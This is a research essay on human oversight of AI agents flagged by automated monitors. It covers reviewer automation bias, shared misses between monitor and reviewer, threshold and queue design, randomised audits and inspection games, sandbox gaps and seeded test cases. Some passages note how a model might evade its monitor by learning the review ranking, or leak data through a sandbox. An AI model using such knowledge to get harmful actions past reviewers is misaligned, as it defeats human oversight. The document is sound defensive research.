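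Their earlier review, published in 2024 and based mostly on older kinds of AI, found a gap of 0.23. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that in that review, a person and an AI working together did better than either alone when the person was the stronger of the two, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that the losses came in decision tasks, while content-creation tasks showed gains. The earlier review's 2022–23 studies showed no overall effect, but the new analysis found losses again.

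Both averages hide large differences between experiments. The benchmark for the combination is also slightly too high, because whoever did better in a given experiment was probably a little lucky. AI agents did most of the work on the new analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

Human review can improve results even when the AI is more accurate on average, if the reviewer catches some of its worst mistakes. Microsoft's product closes the emails it judges harmless without showing them to anyone, and Bono argues that reviewing them would add little because analysts mostly agree with the agent. But the benefit appears larger in his figures when the agent misses a fifth of malicious emails. Analysts would then catch 70% of malicious emails if they reviewed only its "malicious" verdicts and 81% if they reviewed everything. Reviewing everything would also produce more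 false alarms and, in this experiment, give analysts five times as many emails to read.

### Language models in working SOCs

Few studies show how analysts use AI on live cases. Ndichu and colleagues rate only a small part of the research they reviewed as evidence from production or the field.

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts asked GPT-4 to explain commands (31% of queries), write or edit text (22%) and interpret code or scripts (11%). They asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4% of queries. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts prefer to get evidence and make the decision themselves.

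The model may still have influenced the analysts' decisions. Its explanations of commands often included the likely intent and pointed out suspicious behaviour, so an analyst who asked only what a command did could receive something close to a verdict. The researchers did not measure accuracy or speed. GPT-4 had no access to the company's systems, unlike newer tools that gather the evidence themselves.

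Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, built an AI "companion" for a university SOC where two of the researchers worked as analysts. It searches logs, looks up suspicious addresses and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommendation. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 alerts between late April and July 2026. They reused at least some of its text in 91% of their final reports, kept its verdict in 67% and kept its recommendation in 69%.

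The analysts mainly asked for proof. At first the companion described its search results in words, and analysts were unwilling to accept these descriptions even when they were correct. They wanted screenshots from the original tools, like those they already attached to their own reports. In the first four weeks they used the companion on only three alerts. Its use grew after the researchers added screenshots, reaching 48% of the SOC's alerts in the last four weeks. Some of that growth may have come from analysts' familiarity with the companion and from other improvements.

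The overall rates conceal a lopsided pattern. The published totals imply that analysts changed verdicts as follows.

| Companion's verdict | Kept | Changed to a less serious verdict | Changed to a more serious verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38) | 38 | – | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 12 | 26 | 2 |
| Malicious (30) | 22 | 8 | – |

Many of the downgrades were probably right. Fifteen involved the same kind of encrypted connection, which the companion flagged as odd but analysts knew was ordinary on a network full of students' devices. But the analysts never overturned a benign verdict, the kind of advice that misled Bono's analysts most. All 38 benign verdicts may have been correct, but nobody independently checked them, so the study could not reveal a missed attack.

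Banstola and colleagues say the analysts stayed vigilant, and cite one who caught an invented web address by asking the companion where it came from. But one case can't establish how often analysts would catch such inventions. The analysts sent the companion follow-up messages on only 17 of the 108 alerts, although they could also check its evidence without asking. The estimated time savings of 30% to 50% for the three heaviest users depend on the analysts' own estimates of how long the work takes by hand.

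Practitioners worry about trusting AI too much. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations. The interviewees rated over-reliance as the most serious of the five risks the researchers presented, and a few admitted that they did not always verify a model's output. One security chief described the change as "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks". Most wanted models to err towards false alarms and leave the final decision to people, which would lengthen the queues that cause alert fatigue.

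### When monitor and reviewer miss the same things

A second check is most useful when it catches what the first one misses. Suppose an automated check and a person both examine the same 1,000 harmful actions, and either can stop an action. The automated check misses 10% of them and the person misses 20%.

| | Missed by the automated check | Also missed by the person | Stopped only by the person |
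|---|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Fully shared misses | 100 | 100 | 0 |

If the person misses every harmful action that the automated check misses, the person adds nothing. They still catch 80% of harmful actions, but the check has already caught those. Testing the two separately would give the same results whether or not they shared misses, so a company has to test them on the same actions and count the misses they share.

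People and AI miss some of the same cases because those cases are hard for both. In Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, for example, the commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder for the testers too. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) includes the correlation between human and machine errors in its model of team performance. It also cites evidence that social influence can make a group less accurate by making its members' judgements more alike.

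Advice can also lead reviewers to make the same errors as the agent. Bono planted wrong verdicts on almost all the malicious emails in his collection, both easy and hard, so analysts without AI were no more likely to miss those emails than any others. If an agent misses 200 of 1,000 malicious emails, his results imply that unaided analysts would miss 34 of those 200, while analysts who saw the agent's verdicts would miss 92.

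A reviewer who reads only the monitor's summary depends on it even more. If the summary leaves out the step that made an action harmful, reading it carefully won't reveal that step. In one of Banstola and colleagues' cases, the companion reported a known piece of malware as though it were on a university computer. The alert had only linked to that malware as an example, so only someone who went back to the alert could have spotted the mistake.

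Some of Thurner and colleagues' interviewees suggested using a second model to check the first. This helps only as far as the two models make different mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues, who used a second model from another family to audit their own analysis, warn that models from different families may still make similar errors. A person has an advantage when they have information the models lack, as the university's analysts did about their students.

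### Does long use of AI weaken reviewers?

In 1983, psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which operators get less practice as a system does more by itself, but still have to take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same is happening to people who oversee AI agents. They cite research that links sustained use of AI to weaker critical thinking, reduced vigilance and loss of skill. They also warn of a loop in which poor human feedback goes into training later models.

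There is little evidence on whether relying on AI makes security reviewers themselves less skilled. Mitchell and colleagues cite early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but these findings don't show that analysts become worse at recognising attacks. An analyst in Thurner and colleagues' study predicted a generation that relies entirely on AI, and compared the loss of skill to forgetting how to read a paper map. Late in the university study, an analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." These remarks describe expected or actual dependence on AI, but they are not measurements of lost skill.

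AI could also help people learn. A security chief in Thurner and colleagues' study said that new employees learned the job much faster with an AI training tool, which also tested their skills. The greater danger may be to beginners who use AI to make decisions before they can make them alone. Some interviewees thought that beginners had most to gain from a model, while others thought that only experts could reliably spot its errors. The university SOC gave its companion only to experienced analysts for this latter reason. To measure skill loss, a SOC could randomly assign new analysts to work with or without AI for several months, then test both groups on the same cases without AI.

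Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people who oversee them can interpret, override or disregard their output, and can remain aware of their own possible tendency to over-rely on it ("automation bias" in the Act). Under the Act as passed in 2024, this duty would begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, education and law enforcement. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it for those uses, to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

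Awareness may not be enough to change what people do. Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers missed many rare targets despite a warning. Bono's analysts knew how often a "not malicious" verdict was wrong, yet they missed nearly half of the threats that those verdicts had wrongly cleared. Article 14 does not itself require anyone to measure how many of a system's mistakes its human overseers catch.

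## Which flagged AI actions should reach a person, and how many?

Reviewers have limited time, so a company has to choose which flags they review. That choice begins with the monitor's threshold. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* uses the term "fail-safe approach" for setting the threshold low to avoid misses. This approach works only if people judge the thousandth flag about as well as the first.

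### Why more flags can mean fewer catches

In the first section's example, the monitor raised 1,089 flags on 100,000 actions and caught 90 of the 100 harmful ones. Suppose the company sets a stricter threshold and gets only 160 flags, 60 of them for harmful actions, so the monitor misses 30 more. Suppose also that reviewers recognise 80% of the harmful actions they see when they have 160 flags to read, but only 40% when they have 1,089. Reviewers would then recognise 48 harmful actions under the stricter threshold, compared with 36 under the original one.

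| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 1,089 | 160 |
| Harmful actions among them | 90 | 60 |
| Reviewers' hit rate (assumed) | 40% | 80% |
| Harmful actions caught | 36 | 48 |

Reviewers with the heavy load would need a hit rate of 53% (48 of 90) to match the strict threshold. The human hit rates here are illustrative. Nobody seems to have measured how people's hit rate in reviewing AI actions changes with the number of flags.

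Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, treated an automated monitor and its operator as a single detection system, and found that the best threshold for the monitor alone is not the best one for the pair. Similarly, Ryu and Rhee (2008), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems Under a Resource Constraint*, point out that existing economic models assumed that a security officer responds to every alarm without delay, which can make a detector look more valuable than it is.

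*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) applied the idea to AI agents using a simulated reviewer. The reviewer makes no mistakes up to a set number of reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to 20%. With a capacity of 50 reviews, 39% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer was sent all 125 test actions, but only 22% did when it was sent the riskiest 72%. As Turan says, the improvement follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire, so a company can't use the simulation to find its own best threshold.

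### Does a heavier load really lower the hit rate?

*Cyber Vigilance* (Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues, 2016) gives figures for what appears to be the 2014 network-monitoring experiment mentioned earlier. Twenty-four volunteers watched a scrolling list of internet addresses for 40 minutes and pressed a key when an entry matched one already on the screen. When 5% of the updates contained a match, people caught 88.5% of the matches at eight updates a minute but only 55.7% at 16. A fall of that size would be just enough to make the strict threshold better in the example above. When 20% of the updates contained a match, people caught 89% at the slower speed and 77% at the faster one.

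Each condition had just six people. Those with the faster display also had twice as many matches to find, so they still caught more in total, about 18 each compared with 14. A looser flagging threshold does less to make up for a lower catch rate, because most of the flags it adds are harmless.

In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton also found that detection depended on how fast alarms arrived, but not on the share of alarms that were targets, which went up to 10%. Stanton still advises plant designers to define and present alarms better rather than block ones the system has already raised, because operators rarely have to acknowledge alarms in real time. A reviewer with a stored queue also rarely has to respond in real time, and can slow down when the queue gets longer.

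In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, Layman and Roden varied the proportion of false alarms but had both groups judge 50 alarms. Their finding that a higher proportion of false alarms did not significantly lower the hit rate therefore does not count against a workload effect.

In hospitals, people seem to leave more alarms unanswered when their workload is heavier. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* compared 15 participants who used a monitor's default settings with 15 whose settings suited the patient's condition. The second group had fewer alarms and responded to more of them. Across all 30, people who felt a heavier workload responded less (a correlation of −0.54), though this doesn't show which caused which.

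A reviewer who refuses to rush also leaves flags unread. Suppose the reviewer keeps an 80% hit rate but has time for only 200 flags. If they take the 1,089 flags in random order, they see about 17 harmful actions and catch 13. With the strict threshold, they finish the queue of 160 flags and catch 48. If the monitor instead sorts the 1,089 flags by score, the top 200 include those 160 and the next 40, and the reviewer catches about 49. The loose threshold then does no harm, as long as the reviewer starts at the top and stops when time runs out.

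The order of the queue can matter more than its length. Ndichu and colleagues recommend testing alert rankings on only as many alerts as analysts can handle in a day. They also define an "uninvestigated rate", the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision. If a company reported this rate for flags on its agents' actions, outsiders would have one of the numbers missing from the first section's formula.

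### Ranking flags by expected loss per minute

A monitor's score usually reflects how likely an action is to be harmful, which is not enough to put the flags in order. A better rule also takes account of the loss, the reviewer's ability and the time a review takes:

priority = chance of harm × loss × reviewer's hit rate ÷ minutes needed

The numerator is the expected loss that one review prevents. Dividing it by the time the review takes gives the loss prevented per minute, and reviewers take the flags with the highest values first. Suppose reviewers have 600 minutes, are equally good at recognising every kind of harm, and face three kinds of flag. Losses are in arbitrary units.

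| Flagged action | Flags | Chance of harm | Loss if harmful | Minutes per review | Expected loss per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a production password | 50 | 0.2% | 10,000 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Deleting files outside the project | 20 | 10% | 100 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Contacting an unfamiliar website | 200 | 1% | 100 | 5 | 0.2 |

Reading every flagged action would take 1,700 minutes. Under the rule, reviewers read all 50 password flags first, which takes 500 minutes, and then have time for ten deletions. These 60 reviews cover 1,100 of the total expected loss of 1,400. If reviewers catch 80% of the harm in the actions they review, they prevent 880 of that 1,100.

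| How reviewers spend 600 minutes | Passwords | Deletions | Websites | Expected loss covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By expected loss per minute | 50 | 10 | 0 | 1,100 |
| Equal time for each kind | 20 | 20 | 40 | 640 |
| Random order | about 18 | about 7 | about 71 | about 490 |
| Highest chance of harm first | 0 | 20 | 80 | 280 |

Sorting flagged actions by the chance of harm alone does worse than choosing at random, because it puts rare cases with very large losses at the bottom. The advice to sort by score works when the possible losses are similar.

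*The management of intrusion detection* (Çakanyildirim, Yue and Ryu, 2009) shows that leaving a whole class of flags unread, such as the website flags above, can be the best policy, even though it may look negligent. In its model, alarms differ in probability, damage and the cost of investigating them, and a company can gain by ignoring non-critical alarms to save its budget for critical ones that may arrive later. In the example above, all the flags are there from the start. If they arrived over the day, a reviewer who spent the whole morning on deletions might have no time left for password flags that came in the afternoon.

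The hit rate also affects the order in which flagged actions should be reviewed. If reviewers recognised harmful password use less than half as often as harmful deletions, the deletions should come first. With several reviewers, a company has to decide who reviews which actions. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a fraud analyst who is better than the rest of the team at everything. Since nobody can review every case, that analyst should ideally get only those where the others are most likely to make mistakes.

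### What would the biases cost here?

Giving each kind of flag equal time is naive diversification, the habit that led many students in the Purdue experiments to waste part of their defence budgets. In this example, it reduces coverage by 460 units. Abdallah and colleagues model a milder form, in which a defender spends at least a minimum amount on every option. A reviewer who gave each kind of flag at least 100 minutes, and otherwise followed the ranking, would cover 920 units.

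Probability weighting does less damage. To someone with an *a* of 0.5 in Prelec's formula, a 1% chance feels like 12% and a 10% chance like 22%, so website flags seem slightly more urgent per minute than deletions. This person would still read the password flags first but would spend the last 100 minutes on websites, covering 1,020. With an *a* of 0.6, the order would be correct, and most of the Purdue students had less distortion than that. Different numbers could reverse the comparison, but a pre-sorted queue should protect against both errors if reviewers follow it.

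There is also some evidence that people choose to look at rare outcomes more often than they occur. In *The impact of distribution properties on sampling behavior*, participants learning about a skewed set of outcomes spent about 10% of their samples on outcomes with a probability of 1%. For a reviewer, this would be a mistake if the rare cases were no more damaging than the rest, but sensible for the password flags, where a rare harm is a hundred times as severe.

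### How wrong can the estimates be?

The ranking depends heavily on the 0.2% chance of harm for password flags. If the true figure were 0.02%, those flags would be worth no more per minute than the website flags, and reviewers would be spending five-sixths of their time on them for little return. A monitor is well calibrated if its scores match the true frequencies, but checking this takes a lot of data when harm is rare. Reviewers would have to find about 1,500 harmless password flags in a row to rule out a rate of 0.2% with 95% confidence. At 50 flags a day, that would take a month, even if they recognised every case of harm.

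The losses are mostly guesses, but they may not need to be precise. Password flags stay at the top of the list as long as the loss is above 5,000, so a company doesn't need to decide between 8,000 and 20,000. If the estimates run from 500 to 50,000, the ranking is little better than an opinion, and it becomes reasonable to spread some effort across other flags.

People may also disagree about what counts as harmful. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and label the same 125 actions. Their agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the "cautious" one called 45 safe. Human reviewers might agree more or less. A company that hasn't decided how much risk it accepts can't calibrate its monitor, because it has no agreed labels to compare the monitor's scores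 with.

### Why some reviews should be random

If reviewers follow the ranking every day, they will never read a website flag, so the company won't learn whether its 1% estimate is still right. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris, 2024) describes this problem on social media platforms, where people review only the posts that an algorithm passes to them, so the algorithm gets no feedback on the rest. Blocking causes a similar gap. In an example from *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, a shop that declines a suspicious purchase can't find out whether it was fraudulent.

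Reviewing a small random sample of the flags is a remedy that reduces coverage only slightly. If reviewers spend 60 of their 600 minutes on 12 randomly chosen website flags, they review six fewer deletions, and the expected loss they cover falls from 1,100 to 1,052. Every website flag then has a 6% chance of review.

Actions that the monitor did not flag are much harder to sample. The two thresholds in the earlier example divide the 100,000 actions into three groups.

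| Monitor's score | Actions | Harmful | Random reviews needed for a 95% chance of including a harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the strict threshold | 160 | 60 | 7 |
| Between the two thresholds | 929 | 30 | about 90 |
| Below the loose threshold | 98,911 | 10 | about 25,600 |

At five minutes each, 25,600 reviews would take more than 2,100 hours. A company with a strict threshold should therefore concentrate its random reviews just below that threshold, where they are likely to find harmful actions, and read only a few from the rest. It can still estimate the total number of harmful actions if it records how likely each action was to be sampled. If reviewers read 100 of the 929 actions and find three harmful ones, each represents about nine, so the estimate is 28. The true number could plausibly be from about 6 to 80. Repeating the sample every week would narrow that range.

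The few reviews of the lowest-scoring actions can reveal a large failure, though they can't measure the miss rate precisely. If a software update caused the monitor to give low scores to so many harmful actions that they made up 1% of this group, 300 random reviews from the group would have a 95% chance of including at least one.

### What if somebody knows the rule?

Random review also helps when an attacker, or a model trying to evade its monitor, can learn the ranking. Without it, anyone who can make a harmful action look like an ordinary website connection knows that no one will read it. *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018) models the auditing of access to sensitive databases and assumes that would-be violators change their behaviour in response to the audit policy. According to *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019), an early model of this kind made the defender finish every higher-priority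 alert before starting on a lower one, and choose the order before knowing how many alerts would arrive. A later model relaxed this by limiting the resources the defender could use on each type of alert, which leaves some for the others.

Researchers developed the theory of inspection games for problems such as arms control and tax audits, and it can be used to calculate how often to inspect. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) models an inspector who has fewer inspections than there are periods in which the other side could cheat. An inspection always reveals a violation in the same period. Suppose there is one inspection for ten periods, and the cheat would lose as much by being caught as they would gain by getting away with it. The inspector should inspect in the first period with a probability of 1/11. If they haven't used the inspection yet, the probability rises to 1/10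 in the second period, 1/9 in the third, and so on. Calculated at the start, the chance of an inspection is 1/11 for each of the first nine periods and 2/11 for the last.

One inspection in ten is a weak defence, because a cheat planning one violation can still expect 82% of the gain from certain success. Five inspections in ten cut this to 20%. The inspector's best plan doesn't depend on how many violations have already gone unnoticed, which is useful because a reviewer wouldn't know that number either.

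Inspectors do better if they can commit to a random schedule and announce it. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) call this leadership in *Inspection games*. In von Stengel's version of the game, the inspected party then behaves legally as long as any inspections remain. This suggests that a company could safely publish the share of actions it reviews at random, but should not reveal when the day's quota has run out.

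Deterrence depends on the other side weighing the penalty against the gain. An AI agent that misunderstands a request isn't making that comparison, and it is unclear what would count as a penalty for one that is deliberately evading review. Even without deterrence, random review gives every kind of action some chance of reaching a person.

Random selection can give some people a higher chance of being picked than others. *More Research on the Effectiveness of Terrorist Profiling* (Schneier, 2010) quotes the abstract of a paper by William Press on choosing people for extra security screening. Press shows that screening people in proportion to their prior probability of being a threat is no more efficient than choosing them uniformly at random, because screeners keep checking the same innocent people. The best method is to screen in proportion to the square root of that probability. For example,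 suppose one of 100 people is a threat, and there is a 50% chance that this person is one of ten known suspects. Finding the threat takes 80 screenings on average with the square-root method and 100 with either of the others.

The result applies when reviewers repeatedly choose from the same group without keeping track of which members they have already checked, as they might when sampling long-running agents or user accounts. It doesn't apply to a queue of separate flags, where nobody reads the same harmless action twice.

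### When not to ask a person

A review can prevent harm only if it changes what happens, so its value depends on what would happen without it. The ranking above assumes that unreviewed actions go ahead, but a company could instead block them automatically. *Intrusion Prevention in Information Systems* (Yue and Çakanyildirim, 2007) treats how to set the detector and whether to investigate alarms or reject them outright as a single decision.

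In the worked example, blocking every flagged password read and deletion would prevent an expected loss of 1,200 and take no reviewer time. It would also stop about 68 harmless actions. If each of those stops caused a loss of 5 units, the total would be about 340, leaving a net benefit of 860. Reviewers with an 80% hit rate would prevent only slightly more, 880, and blocking would leave them 600 minutes for other work. If stopping a harmless action caused a loss of 50 units, blocking would do far more harm than it prevented. Automatic blocking therefore suits actions that an agent can easily do another way, and human review is more valuable when stopping a harmless action and allowing a harmful one would both do serious harm.

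Another option is to limit the damage in advance with a sandbox, a restricted environment that controls which files an agent can change and which servers it can contact. Anthropic recommends this to reduce approval fatigue. Sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal tests, according to *Claude Code sandboxing*. If all the prompts it removed were for harmless actions, the actions in the remaining prompts would be about six times as likely to be harmful. The 84% figure does not show that people judged the remaining prompts any better, and participants in Yan's study who saw fewer prompts were no better at judging them.

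A sandbox can also leave gaps. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that a sandbox has to restrict both file and network access, because an agent with unrestricted network access could send out secret keys, and one with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox. Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* warns that an agent with any outside connection can still leak data it can read. It also warns that the built-in sandbox for shell commands does not cover Claude Code's own file tools. Someone still has to decide which data the agent may read.

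Reducing the possible loss can achieve more than reviewing faster. Suppose the company in the example replaced its permanent passwords with ones that expire within minutes, and the loss from misuse fell from 10,000 to 100. The password flags would drop to the bottom of the ranking, and reviewers would have time for all the deletions and 80 website flags. With an 80% hit rate, the expected loss remaining after review would fall from 520 to 186. Backups would similarly reduce the loss from deletions, if the agent can't delete the backups too.

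Some flags should not go to a person because the person can't judge them. A user who sees only a request to run "python3 setup.py" has almost no chance of recognising a harmful script, so the flag has a low priority under the ranking rule, no matter how large the possible loss is. The company should give the reviewer better information, or else block or contain the action.

The cases left for people mostly depend on what somebody wanted or was entitled to do. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a proposal for designing software around AI agents, recommends human review when human judgement materially affects the safety or usefulness of the result, while routine work continues within limits set in advance. It also proposes that the system be able to request a review when it detects something the designers did not foresee, such as unusual behaviour or rising costs.

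### How long can an action wait?

If a person has to decide, the action can either wait or go ahead in the meantime. Waiting delays harmless work, while going ahead exposes the system until somebody reads the flag. *A cost-based analysis of intrusion detection system configuration* (2010) compares the two policies and finds that the detector should be set to raise fewer alarms if each alarm blocks the activity.

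Holding an action for review works only if a reviewer gets to it in time. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud in instant payments, gives the bank a limited time to hold a suspicious payment. If no analyst gets to it by then, the payment goes through and can't be reversed. A similar limit on agents' actions would need a rule for what happens when it expires. A long queue is dangerous if unreviewed actions go ahead, but only annoying if they are cancelled, unless stopping halfway also does damage.

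Queues grow quickly as reviewers approach their limit. Suppose one reviewer needs an average of ten minutes per flag, and so can handle six an hour. In the standard queueing model, where flags arrive at random and review times vary, the average time from flag to decision is 20 minutes if three flags arrive each hour, an hour if five arrive, and two hours if 5.5 arrive. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) accordingly lets the penalty it assigns to referring a case to an expert vary with the state of the queue. At three flags an hour, the reviewer is idle half the time, but about a fifth of decisions still take longer than half an hour. For actions that can't wait that long, the reviewer may already have too many flags, and lowering the threshold to fill the idle time would lengthen the delays.

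## How should each review be set up so that reviewers stay accurate?

Even with a short, well-ordered queue, reviewers can miss harm because they expect every flag to be false, trust the monitor's score or stop reading. Airports, hospitals and nuclear power stations have developed ways to keep people accurate in similar work, and most advice for reviewers of AI agents borrows from them. AI companies have published little about their reviewers. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, point out in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) that companies have let outsiders stress-test their monitors but have published no comparable test of their human reviewers.

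| Remedy | Error it should reduce | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded test cases | Missing rare harm | Airport screening and laboratory searches |
| Evidence before the monitor's verdict | Anchoring and automation bias | Estimation experiments |
| Clearer evidence | Missing harm that the prompt hides | Small experiments on people checking AI agents |
| A written reason or specific check | Approving without reading | Proposals, and studies of the problem |
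| Review of whole plans | Approval fatigue | Usage data from coding agents |
| Breaks and rotation | Vigilance decrement | Radar watching and airport practice |
| A second reviewer | One person's misses | Laboratory searches, with mixed results |
| A reviewer with nothing to gain | Approving out of self-interest | Proposals |
| Training and warnings | Automation bias and missed rare harm | Studies in several fields, mostly showing no benefit |

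### Planting known harm among the flags

A seeded test case is a known harmful example placed among real ones. Airports use a version called threat image projection, in which the X-ray machine adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, and the screener has a limited time to spot it. *Using Threat Image Projection Data For Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) explains that the machine then shows whether the screener found or missed the fake. It also shows a message if they raise an alarm on a bag without a fake, so they know that whatever they saw was not part of the test.

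The fake threats counter the prevalence effect by making apparent threats more common. They also give screeners feedback that the job otherwise lacks, and let the airport measure each screener's hit rate. At many European airports, a screener whose hit rate is too low has to retrain and pass a test before going back to work.

The best recent experiment is reported in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026). 102 students searched displays of 12 shapes for a letter T, which appeared in 10% of the displays. Each student searched 250 displays unaided and another 250 with 50 seeded displays added, and saw the right answer after each seeded display. About half the students got the seeded displays in one burst, and the rest got them scattered throughout. Both groups found more of the real Ts when they had seeded displays, by about the same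 amount. False alarms did not rise, so Becker and colleagues conclude that the students got better at finding the target rather than just readier to report it. But false alarm rates were about 2% or lower throughout, so a small increase in readiness to report a target would be hard to detect.

A burst also improved detection among the newly trained airport screeners described earlier. A steady rate, however, lets an employer see whether a reviewer gets worse during a shift. In the experiment, students given the steady rate had to view a fifth more displays, and they spent about 8% longer on real displays that had no target.

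Seeded cases mainly help people find things that look like the seeds. In a second experiment, students searched for either a T or an O, and seeding helped them more with a letter when it appeared in a larger share of the seeded displays. Eye tracking suggested that the seeds drew people's attention towards similar shapes without making them inspect more of the display. A company that plants only file deletions should therefore expect little improvement in catching leaked passwords. Another experiment suggested that the seeds worked by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone did not explain the benefit. Godwin's (2009) thesis on airport screening recommends using more dummy items and having screeners look for only one kind of target at a time. A reviewer could similarly check all the deletions in a queue before starting on the network connections.

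Adding a given number of seeded cases raises the share of harmful actions a reviewer sees by more when real harm is rarer. Among 200 flags with a precision of 8.3%, as in the first section's example, about 17 are harmful, and adding 20 seeded cases doubles the harmful share to 17%. If only one flag in 1,000 is real, the same 20 cases raise the share from 0.1% to about 9%. Reviewers who come to expect the higher share may block more harmless actions, so the company should track their false alarm rate as well as their hit rate.

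### Fakes that look fake

In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 professional screeners rated 600 fake threats from one European airport and judged 34% of them unrealistic. Some had visible errors, such as an object that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. Others showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The screeners judged 65% of the fakes unrealistic when they were added to loose items in a tray, but only 8% when they were added to bags.

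A screener who learns to spot these errors can score well without getting better at finding weapons. The airport's average hit rate of 88% may therefore overstate how well its screeners find weapons. But the ratings may exaggerate the problem, because the participants had just spent an hour learning what the errors looked like. They rated only 14% of the images as artificial in general.

Seeded records of an AI agent's work could have similar giveaways, such as a user name that nobody recognises or a harmful command with no connection to the task. The company's own past incidents, with the names and details changed, are probably the best source for these records. The seeded action must exist only as text, so that nothing runs if the reviewer approves it.

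Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws throughout agents' activity, not just in the actions the monitor flags, to test the monitor and the reviewers together. They compare this to the testing of US clinical laboratories, which must process samples whose results only the regulator knows. They warn that such tests probably overstate how many real flaws are caught, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving reviewers who miss a test case a break, a different task or retraining. They acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge staff.

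### How many test cases does it take?

A reviewer who catches 40 of 50 seeded cases has a measured hit rate of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 67% to 89%. For a reviewer who catches eight of ten, the interval runs from 49% to 94%, which is too wide to be of much use. For one who catches 160 of 200, it narrows to between 74% and 85%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the hit rate from 80% to 60%, a company would need about 80 cases before the fall and 80 after it. A small team can measure its overall hit rate within a month or so, but comparing individual reviewers will take much longer.

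The test also needs harmless cases, because a reviewer who blocked everything would score 100% on the harmful ones. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) calculates how precisely such a test estimates d′, a measure of how well a reviewer tells harmful cases from harmless ones. In the paper's example, 100 harmful and 100 harmless cases give an estimate accurate to within about 0.5. Using 400 harmless cases improves this to about 0.3.

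Test cases measure how well reviewers find the kinds of harm somebody thought to plant. To learn about other kinds, companies could record whether each defect in an AI's work was found during review, after review or only once the work was in use, as *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes. The record will be incomplete because some harm is never found, but a series of harmful actions that reviewers approved would be a warning even if the reviewers scored well on the test cases.

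### The evidence first, then the verdict

The simplest remedy for anchoring on the monitor's score is to show reviewers the record first and reveal the score after they enter a provisional judgement.

There is little direct evidence that the order matters. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) describes an experiment in which about 290 people saw a number either before or after background information and then made an estimate. Those who saw the number first moved on average 51% of the way from it to the true answer, while those who saw it afterwards moved 68% of the way. This difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but the published effect size is well below what these averages imply, so the exact figures are doubtful. In the pathology experiment, Rosbach and colleagues found that seeing the AI's figure moved experts' estimates towards it, whether that made them more or less accurate.

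Delaying the score can do harm if the monitor is more accurate than the reviewer. Analysts in the phishing trial would have made fewer mistakes if they had accepted every verdict, so a procedure that made them more independent could have made them less accurate. A stronger reason to ask for a provisional judgement is that it shows what the reviewer would have decided alone. The company needs that information to find out whether its reviewers and its monitor miss the same things. Delaying the score also slows the review, and Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI. It only partly removes the monitor's influence, because a reviewer looking at a flag already knows that the monitor found something.

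Reviewers should be able to answer "can't tell". *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes several experiments in which people who received advice from an AI were less willing to suspend judgement, even when the advice was wrong. Paying them for accuracy made them more willing, but still less willing than people who received no advice. This is another reason to ask reviewers for their judgement before showing them the score.

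### What should a flag show?

Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed SOC staff and concluded that a useful alarm is reliable, explainable, analytical, contextual and transferable. Their list was for conventional alarms, but it can be adapted into five questions about an AI agent's flag. The answers in the table are invented, and they use the example of the user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches".

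| Quality | Question about the flag | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | How often are flags like this one right? | 9 of the last 100 were harmful |
| Explainable | Why did the monitor raise it? | The command deletes branches on the shared server |
| Analytical | Can the reviewer examine the evidence? | A link to the command and the 14 branches it would delete |
| Contextual | What did the user ask for, and what is allowed? | The user's exact words, and the fact that three branches belong to a colleague |
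| Transferable | Could another reviewer take over or learn from the case? | Notes on how colleagues decided two similar flags |

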